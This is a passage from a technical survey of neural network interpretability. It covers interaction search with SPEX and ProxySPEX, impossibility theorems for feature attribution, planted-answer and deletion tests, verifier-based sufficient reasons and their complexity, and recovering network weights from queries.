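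A tree for the AND of $x_2$ and $x_3$ predicts 0 if $x_2$ is off. If $x_2$ is on, it splits on $x_3$ and predicts 1 if $x_3$ is on and 0 if it is off. The split on $x_3$ gives coefficients of ½ for the empty set and −½ for {3}. Combining these with the 0 from the other branch gives ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for {2}, −¼ for {3} and ¼ for {2, 3}, which is the Fourier expansion of the AND.

A tree of depth $d$ can produce up to $4^d$ coefficients, so the algorithm keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on film reviews and on matching photographs with captions. The algorithm then re-estimates the chosen coefficients from the original queries if doing so improves the predictions.

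Fitting the trees takes time, which reduces the overall benefit. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, the larger model used for captions. The advantage should be greater when each query takes longer.

### When the hierarchy fails

The XOR pair in the seven-switch example has one of the largest coefficients, but {6} and {7} both have coefficients of zero. This breaks the rule that ProxySPEX relies on. The algorithm builds a tree by choosing the split that most reduces the prediction error at each step. Splitting on $x_6$ alone seems useless, because the average output is the same whether switch 6 is on or off.

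ProxySPEX might still find this pair by luck. It builds at least 500 trees, and some may split on $x_6$ by chance, after which a split on $x_7$ helps a great deal. For a parity of five switches, four random splits in a row would have to land on different members of the parity. With 1,000 switches, that happens about once in eight billion tries.

Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on a function made from ten random sets of five variables, in which no smaller subset had an effect of its own. On a function that also included every subset of such sets, the trees did much better than a Lasso, a random forest or a small neural network. So it matters which kind of function trained networks resemble.

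To find out, they ran SPEX on 20 examples each from the review and caption tasks until its coefficients explained more than 90% of the variance. They then listed the sets of variables with the largest coefficients, removed one variable at a time from each set, and calculated how often the smaller set was also on the list. The average was always above 80%.

This average can be high even when the hierarchy fails for an important interaction. The seven-switch example scores 8/9, or 89%, even though the XOR pair, which accounts for 2/7 of the variance, has no support. If the empty set is on the list, every single-variable set counts as fully supported. A list with the empty set, 79 single variables and 20 unsupported pairs would therefore score 80%.

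A second, more reassuring measure is the share of sets that can be built up from the empty set by adding one variable at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. This share was close to 100% in both tasks, so unsupported interactions must have been rare among the largest coefficients that SPEX recovered.

SPEX may have missed other interactions. It doesn't assume a hierarchy, so the test isn't circular, but it is designed for sets of no more than about five variables. The test also used only examples where SPEX works well, explaining at least 90% of the variance, and isolated interactions could account for some of the remainder. In the earlier experiments with Llama, SPEX didn't explain 90% of the variance on average for any length of question-answering input. The hierarchy could be weaker on those tasks, where models have to combine information from different places.

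### Are trained networks sparse?

Other researchers have looked for sparsity in AND and OR interactions between input variables. An AND interaction contributes to the output when a mask keeps all the variables in a set, while an OR interaction contributes when it keeps at least one. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 to 150 such interactions are typically enough to reproduce a language model's score for the next word under every possible mask. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that a small fraction of interactions are large and most are close to zero.

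These results cover very short lists of variables. Lou and colleagues chose ten meaningful words from each prompt, left the others in place, and tested all 1,024 ways of masking the ten. Ten words give 55 single words and pairs, so 50 to 150 interactions is often more than all of those combined, though still a small share of the 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions. The results don't show how the number of interactions grows for a prompt with hundreds of words.

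The method also looks for the sparsest description it can find. ANDs alone or ORs alone could describe any function of the masks, so there are many ways to divide each output between them. The algorithm chooses the division that minimises the total size of the effects, allowing for a small amount of noise and discarding weak interactions. Because there are about twice as many possible effects as masks, this kind of optimisation can set around half the effects to zero for any function. Reducing the number of effects to 150 requires real structure in the network, but a fair test would compare the result with what the same algorithm finds in a function without such structure.

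Comparing models provides some independent support. For the same prompt and predicted word, Lou and colleagues found that pairs of models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The shared interactions were stronger and usually involved fewer words. The model-specific ones largely cancelled out, which suggests that some of them are closer to noise than to anything the model uses consistently. The experiment used only 20 samples from each of two datasets and relatively small models.

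There is also a theorem, which Lou and colleagues take from earlier work by Ren and others. It says that a network has few strong interactions if it meets three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some fixed number of variables.
- Revealing more variables raises the output on average.
- The average output doesn't fall too sharply when variables are hidden. If $\bar u(m)$ is the average increase over the fully masked input when $m$ variables are visible, then for some constant $p$ and any smaller number $m'$, $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$.

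The seven-switch example satisfies all three assumptions, but the hardest functions to search do not. A network that computes only the XOR of two switches violates the second, because its output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the switches are turned on. A network that computes only the AND of 40 switches violates the third, because its output is 0 until all of them are visible. The theorem explains why networks that satisfy its assumptions are sparse, but an investigator can't use it to rule out hidden conditions without first checking that the network satisfies them.

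A model's scores can have a low degree, meaning that interactions among many inputs contribute little, without being sparse. The scores of Hoyt and Owen's digit classifier have a low degree, but hundreds of pixels may contribute to them, in which case SPEX would need many more bins. Sparsity is more plausible for a question whose answer depends on three sentences out of a hundred.

When the effects are mostly separate, looking for interactions may not be worth the extra queries. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the internal parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic, and found that one score per part, estimated from 300 queries, did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500.

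All of these measurements describe behaviour on masked inputs, and SPEX and ProxySPEX use masks that hide about half of the variables. Only about one such mask in 1,024 keeps all the words in a ten-word interaction. If the interaction has an effect only when all ten words are present, it contributes almost nothing to the variance of the masked outputs, even if it completely changes the answer to the original prompt. A network can therefore look sparse, and a few coefficients can predict nearly all its masked outputs, while the explanation leaves out the combination that produced the answer.

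## Checking that the inputs found are the right ones

An explanation can fit masked inputs well and still be wrong. Investigators can also check whether it predicts the effect of some other change, test the method on a network whose decisive inputs they already know, or prove that the remaining inputs can't alter the network's answer. Proof gives the most assurance but is only feasible for fairly small or specially built networks.

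### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of attribution methods, using an input's score to infer how a small change in that input would affect the output can be no better than guessing. For example, if one of these methods gives the income entry on a loan application a positive score, the applicant can't reliably conclude that a slightly higher income would raise the output.

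The group consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the change in output from the baseline, with the baseline output now averaged over a distribution $\mu$ of inputs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each variable, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, it gives each variable the score that variable would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients generally has both properties, and so does the common version of SHAP, which computes Shapley values using baseline values drawn from the marginal distribution.

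For an additive function, these properties leave only one possible score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The score compares the function's value at the actual input with its average value at the baseline, and it doesn't depend on the slope at the actual input. The table shows three functions of one variable, scored at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0.

| Function | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
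|---|---:|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(3x,\ 2 - x)$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $\max(1 - x,\ x)$ | 0 | Output rises |

If $x$ is income, a score of 1 can come from a network whose output rises with income or from one whose output falls. A score of 0 doesn't mean that income has no effect on the output. A small ReLU network can compute a function of any of these kinds, and the scores are exact, so more queries wouldn't help tell them apart.

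The general proof works the same way. Choose any behaviour near the actual input, and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues bend the function away from the input until its baseline average produces that score, without touching its behaviour nearby. Now suppose an investigator uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with $x_j$. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all the networks whose output rises, and the specificity the lowest over all those whose output falls. The theorem says that

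$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The proof assumes that $x_j$ can vary continuously around its current value and that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to contain the bent functions. ReLU networks of modest size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores give the right answer.

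Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted a Shapley value close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't strictly cover criteria that are either applied or not. But the same inference can fail for on/off inputs too. In the seven-switch example, $x_6$ has a Shapley value of zero even though flipping it always changes the output.

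The failures also occur in functions drawn at random. Suppose $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $x = 1$ is scored against baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average between ½ and 1. The argument used by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs for about 30% of these functions. The gradient always gets the sign right here because it is the slope.

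Bilodeau and colleagues report that Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved an impossibility result about a different weakness: scores that change continuously with the input can fail near a decision boundary, where the right advice switches abruptly.

### Tests on eight datasets

A theorem about all possible networks might not apply to trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables about wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images.

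They took 20 examples from each dataset and asked, for individual variables, whether raising the variable would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to that variable. To find the true answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example, with the variable moved by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted those answers.

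SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

The results for tables are stronger evidence against the methods than the results for images. The image tests were limited to single pixels, which rarely affect a classification on their own, and the SHAP scores came from an approximation that hides pixels in groups. The image tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the methods can find an important region of a picture.

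For a table with ten variables, finding the true answers took about 200 queries per example. Computing the SHAP scores took about 50,000 runs of the network, since it combined 500 masks with 100 baseline examples. The scores usually predicted the true answers no better than chance.

### Asking the network one precise question

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that an investigator should decide exactly what they want to know and query the network to find it out. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark. The investigator chooses $\delta$, the most the watermark's brightness may change, and $\varepsilon$, the smallest change in the output that matters. They then try random brightness values within that range and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$.

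If the network ignores the watermark, the output never moves, so there are no false alarms. To limit the chance of missing a real effect, they have to assume that the output can't change faster than some rate $L$. If the output moves by $\varepsilon$ at one brightness value, it must then still differ from the original output for a distance of $\varepsilon / L$ on either side. With $m$ queries, the probability of detecting the effect is at least

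$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^m.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. (If the largest change is at the edge of the range, the affected stretch may be only half as wide, and it takes eleven queries to pass 90%.)

A watermark usually covers several pixels, which the network may use in combination. The same accuracy takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels that vary independently, and about 200 million for 20. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no test can do much better in the worst case. The investigator also needs a value for $L$, which is usually unknown for a real network, and the guarantee fails if that value is too small.

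The scores can still be useful despite the theorem. It shows that a rich class of networks contains pairs that the scores can't distinguish, but not that training is likely to produce such pairs. Someone who showed that a network is nearly linear over the relevant range could rely on its scores there. The theorem also doesn't imply that SHAP or Integrated Gradients incorrectly divides the difference from the baseline among the inputs, but it is a mistake to use that division to predict what a small change to an input would do.

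### Planting the answer

The seven-switch example is a planted-answer test, since its formula gives the correct answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a collection of such tests for neural networks. Each pairs a dataset with a small network whose weights the researchers chose by hand, so they can derive the correct attributions from its structure. These attributions, like those from most attribution methods, are relative to a baseline, so a method that uses a different baseline can disagree with them without being wrong about the network.

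*ShapBPT* (2026) plants the answer in photographs. If $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to an object and $S$ is the set that a mask keeps, the test function is

$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|},$$

the fraction of the object that remains visible. On 574 photographs, dividing the picture into regions that follow its content located the object better than dividing it without regard to content, for the same number of queries. A real classifier might recognise a dog from its face alone or from the grass behind it, so an outline of the dog would be an unreliable answer key. The test function removes this uncertainty, but it is also about as easy as a test can be, because every pixel's effect simply adds to the others'.

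Results on one planted function don't necessarily carry over to another. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial tables with known answers and found that none did best under all conditions. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy rather than its reputation.

The answer key can also be wrong in the same way as the methods it tests. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a component's true importance as its marginal contribution to the prediction, measured by intervention. If the intervention removes one component and leaves the others in place, both OR switches in the seven-switch example count as unimportant, and leave-one-out is scored as correct when it misses them.

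### Making sure the network uses the planted answer

Networks built by hand may not resemble trained ones. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative in which Bastings and others add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that appears only with one label. They train the network, confirm that it relies on the word, and then check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top.

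Confirming that the network uses the shortcut is essential. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) added rules to the instructions of five language models, such as that a certain word or pair of words should override the usual decision. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, followed the rules in 33.7% of 172 checks, while the largest, with 27 billion, followed them in 96.5%. On yes-or-no decisions, the smallest model always followed rules that any one of several words could trigger, but failed on rules that required two words together. If an attribution method had given those two words low scores, it might have been describing the model correctly.

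Checking against evidence marked by people has a similar weakness. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on automatic tests often fail to pick out the words marked as evidence in a collection called ERASER. The methods may be wrong, or the network may be using different words than a person would.

Tests should also include cases with nothing to find, because in any search through thousands of combinations, some will look important by chance. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studies how language models' answers vary with six characteristics of an imagined person. The researchers rebuild real answers from group averages and the leftover differences, each given a random sign, to keep the noise realistic. In some versions they shift the answers for a few combinations of characteristics by a known amount, then measure how many of these a method finds and how many of its findings are correct.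 In other versions they add no shifts, so every interaction between characteristics that the method reports is a false positive.

### Deletion tests

Nobody can plant an answer in a network that someone else has already trained. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which removes the input variables in order of their scores and watches how quickly the output falls. If $x^{-k}$ is the input with its $k$ highest-ranked variables replaced by baseline values, and $x^{+k}$ is the baseline with only those $k$ variables restored, then

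$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x^{+k}).$$

A good ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The comparison of the bandit algorithm with SHAP and ContextCite used a short version of the deletion test, which removed only the top-ranked sentence.

A ranking can achieve the best possible deletion score and still be badly wrong about which inputs matter, because the score depends only on how fast the output falls as inputs are removed. In the seven-switch example with everything on, the output falls fastest if the investigator removes $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_4$ and $x_5$. Removing $x_2$ makes the AND false, so $x_3$ no longer matters. Removing either XOR switch, $x_6$ or $x_7$, raises the output until the other is removed too. The best ranking can therefore put $x_3$, $x_6$ and $x_7$ at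 the bottom, below every idle switch.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce pixel rankings with good deletion and insertion scores. Gradients can't pass through sorting, so they replace it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can partly occupy several ranks. The resulting maps follow the edges of objects more closely and score better than those of earlier methods. But once a method has trained on a test, a high score on that test is weaker evidence that it has found the right pixels. Schinagl and colleagues had to discourage pixel-level shortcuts by ranking whole regions and varying the grid during training.

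In a deletion test, as in occlusion, the replacement values themselves may cause the output to drop. One remedy is to retrain the network on inputs with the same variables removed, so that such inputs are familiar to it. But the new network may rely on other variables instead, as with the retrained networks for student grades and diabetes. The test can then count a variable as irrelevant even though the original network depended on it.

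### Correlated inputs

Correlated variables also make it hard to confirm a result by repeating it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are often strongly correlated. If the model is trained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability of this kind.

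There is a proof that no ranking of correlated variables can be at once faithful to each trained model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two equally good models rely on the variables in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to both has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable.

When two correlated variables are equally informative, how much higher one scores than the other depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, the paper's formula for the ratio between their scores is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, one variable would look 2.8 times as important as the other only because a tree happened to use it first. For neural networks, the ratio depends on the random initial weights.

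Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models, so that reversals fall below 1% and equally informative variables come out tied. The average is useful to someone who wants to know which measurements help predict defaults, but not to an applicant refused by one particular network, which may really have used income and not the debt ratio. If the scores differ between two retrained networks, that isn't evidence that either network's scores are wrong.

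The paper is a long report by independent researchers, and much of its evidence concerns boosted trees. A computer has checked its proofs, but not whether their assumptions fit real models. The paper also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both.

### Sufficient reasons

All these tests sample the network's behaviour, but establishing that some inputs are enough to determine an answer requires ruling out every exception.

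Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call a sufficient set of input variables a sufficient reason. If $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is an input that takes the variables in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$, then $S$ is a sufficient reason for $f(x)$ when

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The set of all variables is always sufficient, so the interesting sufficient sets are the small ones. In the seven-switch example with every switch on, the two smallest sufficient sets have six switches each and differ only in whether they contain $x_4$ or $x_5$. Both include the XOR switches, even though those switches have Shapley values of zero.

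For continuous inputs, researchers usually weaken the definition by letting the other variables move only within a distance $\epsilon$ of their actual values. A proof then covers every input in that region, including those that sampling would miss, but none outside it. If $\epsilon$ is small, a set of pixels can be sufficient when the other pixels change slightly in brightness, even though hiding those other pixels would change the network's answer.

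### Removing variables with a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries to prove the claim for the whole region, typically by calculating bounds on each layer's outputs and splitting the region into cases when the bounds are too loose. If the claim is false, it can return a counterexample.

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is greedy deletion. It starts with every variable fixed at its actual value, then goes through the variables one at a time. It frees each variable and uses the verifier to check whether the answer can now change. The variable stays free if the answer can't change and is fixed again if it can.

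With every switch on in the seven-switch example, freeing $x_1$ allows the output to fall to 2, so $x_1$ stays fixed. $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay fixed for the same reason. Freeing $x_4$ can't change the output while $x_5$ is still on, so $x_4$ stays free. $x_5$ then has to stay fixed, because the OR could become 0 if both were free. Freeing either XOR switch can change the output, so both stay fixed, and the idle switches become free. The result is one of the two smallest sets, and testing $x_5$ before $x_4$ would have given the other.

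This takes one verifier call per variable, and a single pass is enough. A variable that must stay fixed when it is tested can't be freed later, because freeing other variables only gives the output more ways to change. The final set is therefore subset-minimal, meaning that removing any variable from it would break the guarantee.

A subset-minimal set isn't always the smallest. Suppose a network approves a loan if $x_1$ is on or if both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are on, and an applicant has all three. The smallest sufficient reason is $x_1$ alone, but if greedy deletion frees $x_1$ first, it has to keep both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

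### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Barceló and colleagues compared how hard several such tasks are for different types of model with on/off inputs. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layers. It adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that alter the answer | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
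| Check that a set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can changing at most five inputs alter this answer?" is in NP because the changed input is the proof. coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof. "Is this set sufficient?" is in coNP because one counterexample shows that it isn't. The complete problems in a class are the hardest in it, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve NP-complete or coNP-complete problems in polynomial time.

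The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is one level harder. Its questions have the form "Is there a choice that works for every possible response?" A chess player asks such a question when looking for a move that leaves them ahead whatever the opponent replies. Here the choice is a set of at most $k$ variables, and the responses are all the settings of the others. Even if someone guesses the right set, confirming it is a coNP-complete problem. An algorithm that could answer any NP question instantly would still have to search through the possible sets.

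Multilayer networks are this hard because they can compute any logical formula. A ReLU unit that computes $1 - x$ acts as a NOT gate, and the unit that added up 40 switches and subtracted 39 acts as an AND gate. Any puzzle written with these gates is therefore also a question about some network with only a few layers.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extend the result to continuous inputs and prove that finding a set guaranteed to be within a factor of slightly less than $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest is also $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. For an image of 784 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28. Replacing the other variables with a single baseline value reduces checking a set to one query, but finding a smallest set is still NP-complete. These are worst-case results, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so some trained networks may be much easier.

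### Allowing a few exceptions

A single rare exception disqualifies a set, so sufficient reasons can become too large to be useful. It seems reasonable to require only that the answer stay the same with, say, 80% probability when the other variables take random values, although greedy deletion can then fail.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" when two switches agree, and each is on 10% of the time, independently of the other. For an input with both on, the output is "yes". If we free one switch, it agrees with the other only 10% of the time, which is below the required 80%, so greedy deletion keeps both. If we free both, they agree 82% of the time, mostly because both are off. The empty set therefore meets the requirement, but greedy deletion doesn't find it because it frees only one switch at a time.

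Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that this difficulty disappears for global explanations. When the probability is averaged over all inputs, fixing another variable can never lower it. If the distribution is a fixed list of examples, greedy deletion then finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding such a set for a single input remains NP-hard.

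Using only listed examples limits how much this tells us. The algorithm calculates the probability from the listed examples that share the values of the fixed variables. If the list gives incomes to the penny, each applicant may have a unique income. Fixing income then leaves only the applicant's own entry, so income looks sufficient by itself even if it doesn't affect the network's output.

### Additive networks

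The search is far easier for a neural additive model, which gives each input variable its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest sufficient set with about $\log_2 n$ verifier calls on the whole model.

Suppose such a model approves a loan when its total is at least 0, and an applicant's total is 5. The verifier works out how far each variable's contribution could fall within the permitted region. Say the largest falls for five variables are 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Because the contributions are separate, the worst total fall is the sum of the free variables' falls. Freeing the variables with the smallest falls first gives 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, which is safe because it is less than 5, but freeing the next one would bring the sum to 6.5. The two remaining variables, with falls of 6 and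 3, therefore form a smallest sufficient set. Greedy deletion in an unlucky order could free the variables with falls of 3 and 2 and then have to keep the other three.

Once the variables are in order, the algorithm can find the cut-off by repeated halving. To sort them, it needs only tight enough bounds on the falls, not the exact values. Getting these bounds takes extra verifier calls, but each involves one small network, and a computer can run them in parallel.

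The researchers compared this algorithm with greedy deletion in two orders. The table gives the average number of variables in the set and the average time.

| Dataset | Sorted search | Greedy, in listed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

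The sets are guaranteed to be the smallest possible. The algorithm was also much faster on two of the three datasets, but on the home-equity loans it was slower than greedy deletion in either order.

The same experiments show that sampling can be misleading. The researchers replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced test points, which cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. The resulting sets were smaller, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient for the credit data and 25% for the home-equity loans. The samples had missed narrow dips in the functions, even though each function had only one input.

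The drawback is that an additive model can't represent interactions, so it couldn't compute the AND, the OR or the XOR in the seven-switch example. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to additive models that include terms for groups of variables. These models are much more accurate than purely additive ones, and the method found much smaller sets than greedy deletion with a verifier. If the variables in a term have only a few possible values, the algorithm can list the combinations. In the seven-switch example, it would list 2 settings for $x_1$ and 4 for each of the three pairs, 14 in all, if the investigator already knew which switches went together.

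### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ordinary networks aren't divided into such terms, so researchers have tried to reduce the work in other ways. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for sufficient sets in a simplified version of the network and restores detail where the simplification is too crude. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) introduces FaVeX, an algorithm that is up to ten times faster than earlier ones on small, fully connected networks.

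FaVeX can also produce explanations for image networks with hundreds of thousands of units. However, these networks had special training that makes it easier to prove that small input changes won't affect the answer, and the explanations meet a relaxed definition that allows for variables the verifier can't settle in practice.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to give a sufficient reason along with each answer. During training, the network processes each input twice, once unchanged and once with everything outside its chosen set replaced. It is penalized if the answer changes and also for choosing a large set. This works for ordinary image and language architectures, and because training includes altered inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to the network. But the penalties encourage sufficiency without proving it, and the method can't explain a network already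 trained without it.

There is still no way to obtain a proof for the largest networks. Every method that proves sufficiency over a continuous region depends on verifiers, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* acknowledges that these have improved rapidly but still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

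## From inputs to weights

A verifier needs the network's weights, which someone who can only run queries doesn't have. Input search can sometimes recover them, because some networks' outputs contain enough information to work out the weights. But input search alone doesn't show which weights matter, because finding out what depends on a weight requires changing it or calculating what would happen if it changed.

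### Recovering weights from queries

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) recover weights by looking for kinks in the output. Each unit in a ReLU network adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted inputs before applying ReLU. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function, so its output changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the input space. When a unit switches, that rate changes suddenly, producing a kink.

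Suppose a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$. If the investigator sets $x_2$ to 0 and raises $x_1$ from 0, the unit switches on at $x_1 = 2$. With $x_2$ at 2, it switches on at $x_1 = 1$. The line through these two points, $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$, gives the unit's weights and bias but not their scale, because $4x_1 + 2x_2 = 8$ is the same line.

To find a kink, the investigator compares the slopes on two neighbouring stretches of a line. If they differ, a kink is nearby, and repeating the comparison on shorter stretches narrows down its position. Twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth of the original length. With $n$ inputs, the boundary where a unit switches is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and about $n$ nearby points on it determine its direction.

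In a network with several hidden layers, only the boundaries of first-layer units are flat everywhere. The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. To identify first-layer units, the algorithm fits a hyperplane at each kink and checks whether distant points on that hyperplane are also kinks. If they are, the unit belongs to the first layer.

The algorithm uses the bends to recover the weights between layers, one layer at a time. When a first-layer unit switches off, its contribution to a second-layer unit disappears, and the size of the bend shows how large that contribution was.

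Rolnick and Körding expect recovering the first layer to take only slightly more queries than the number of weights when all the layers have the same width. They tested the method on small networks, some untrained, some trained on handwritten digits and some trained to memorise 1,000 random points. It accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They varied the width of some layers and kept the others at only ten units. Adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail because the noise hides the kinks.

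This kind of search can use inputs that would never occur in practice, which sometimes makes it easy. Triggering the ReLU unit that adds up 40 switches and subtracts 39 takes about a trillion queries with random on/off settings. But if the investigator can enter any number, raising one of the 40 inputs to 100 turns the unit on, so $n$ queries identify all 40.

A network can prevent this by first limiting each input to the range from 0 to 1, using two extra units to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. The 40-switch unit then activates only where the 40 limited values add up to more than 39, and a random line almost never passes through that region. Recovering the unit's weights is then as hard as finding its trigger.

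### Training a copy

In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) recover larger networks by training copies of them. They start with several candidate networks and train each one to reproduce the hidden network's outputs. They then search for inputs on which the candidates disagree most, starting from random values and following gradients, much as activation maximisation does. They query the hidden network on these inputs to see which candidates are wrong, add the results to the training data, and repeat.

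Recovering the weights of an arbitrary network is NP-hard. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the worst cases by considering only networks that people are likely to train. They assume that they know the architecture and that the owner used standard methods to scale the data, choose the initial weights and train the network.

| Units in each layer, including inputs and outputs | Weights and biases | Queries | Largest error |
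|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 784, 128, 10 | 102,000 | 550,000 | 0.00005 |
| 784, 128, 80, 40, 32, 16, 10 | 116,000 | 3.3 million | 0.0001 |
| 3,072, 512, 100 | 1.6 million | 5.5 million | 0.00009 |

In September 2024, Goldfeder and colleagues described these as the largest and deepest exact reconstructions they knew of. The largest has only one hidden layer, and a language model with 200 billion weights is more than 100,000 times its size. The method also failed on some architectures. It worked best when the layers gradually became narrower and sometimes failed when they narrowed too quickly or too slowly. In the most common failure, the average error fell but a few weights stayed wrong.

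### What queries can't recover

Networks with different weights and biases can compute the same function. If we double the bias and every weight going into a ReLU unit and halve every weight coming out, the output stays the same for every input. The same is true if we swap two units in a layer along with their connections. We can therefore recover the weights and biases from inputs and outputs only up to scaling and reordering.

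Other weights may be impossible to recover. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$. The unit never switches on, so its outgoing weights could have any value without changing the output. The same problem arises if a unit in one layer is always off whenever a particular unit in the previous layer is on. Rolnick and Körding point out that a small change to the weight between them then doesn't affect any output. Goldfeder and colleagues prevented units from being permanently off by using a version of ReLU that lets a small fraction of each negative number through.

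Duplicate units cause a different ambiguity. If two units have identical incoming weights, and their outgoing weights to the next unit are 2 and 3, the outputs reveal only that the two outgoing weights add up to 5.

Even a successful reconstruction gives an investigator only a list of numbers. Anyone can download the weights of an open language model without learning which of them produced a particular answer. A weight's size isn't a reliable guide either, because multiplying the weights going into a unit by a million and dividing those coming out by a million leaves every output unchanged.

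### Removing one weight at a time

The equivalent of leave-one-out for weights is to set one weight to zero, run the network on a set of test inputs, and record how much its loss rises. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Repeating this for each of a million weights with 1,000 test inputs takes a billion runs, or about 12 days at 1,000 runs a second.

An investigator who can compute derivatives can estimate the same effects much faster. If we change the weights by small amounts $\Delta w_i$, the loss $L$ changes by approximately

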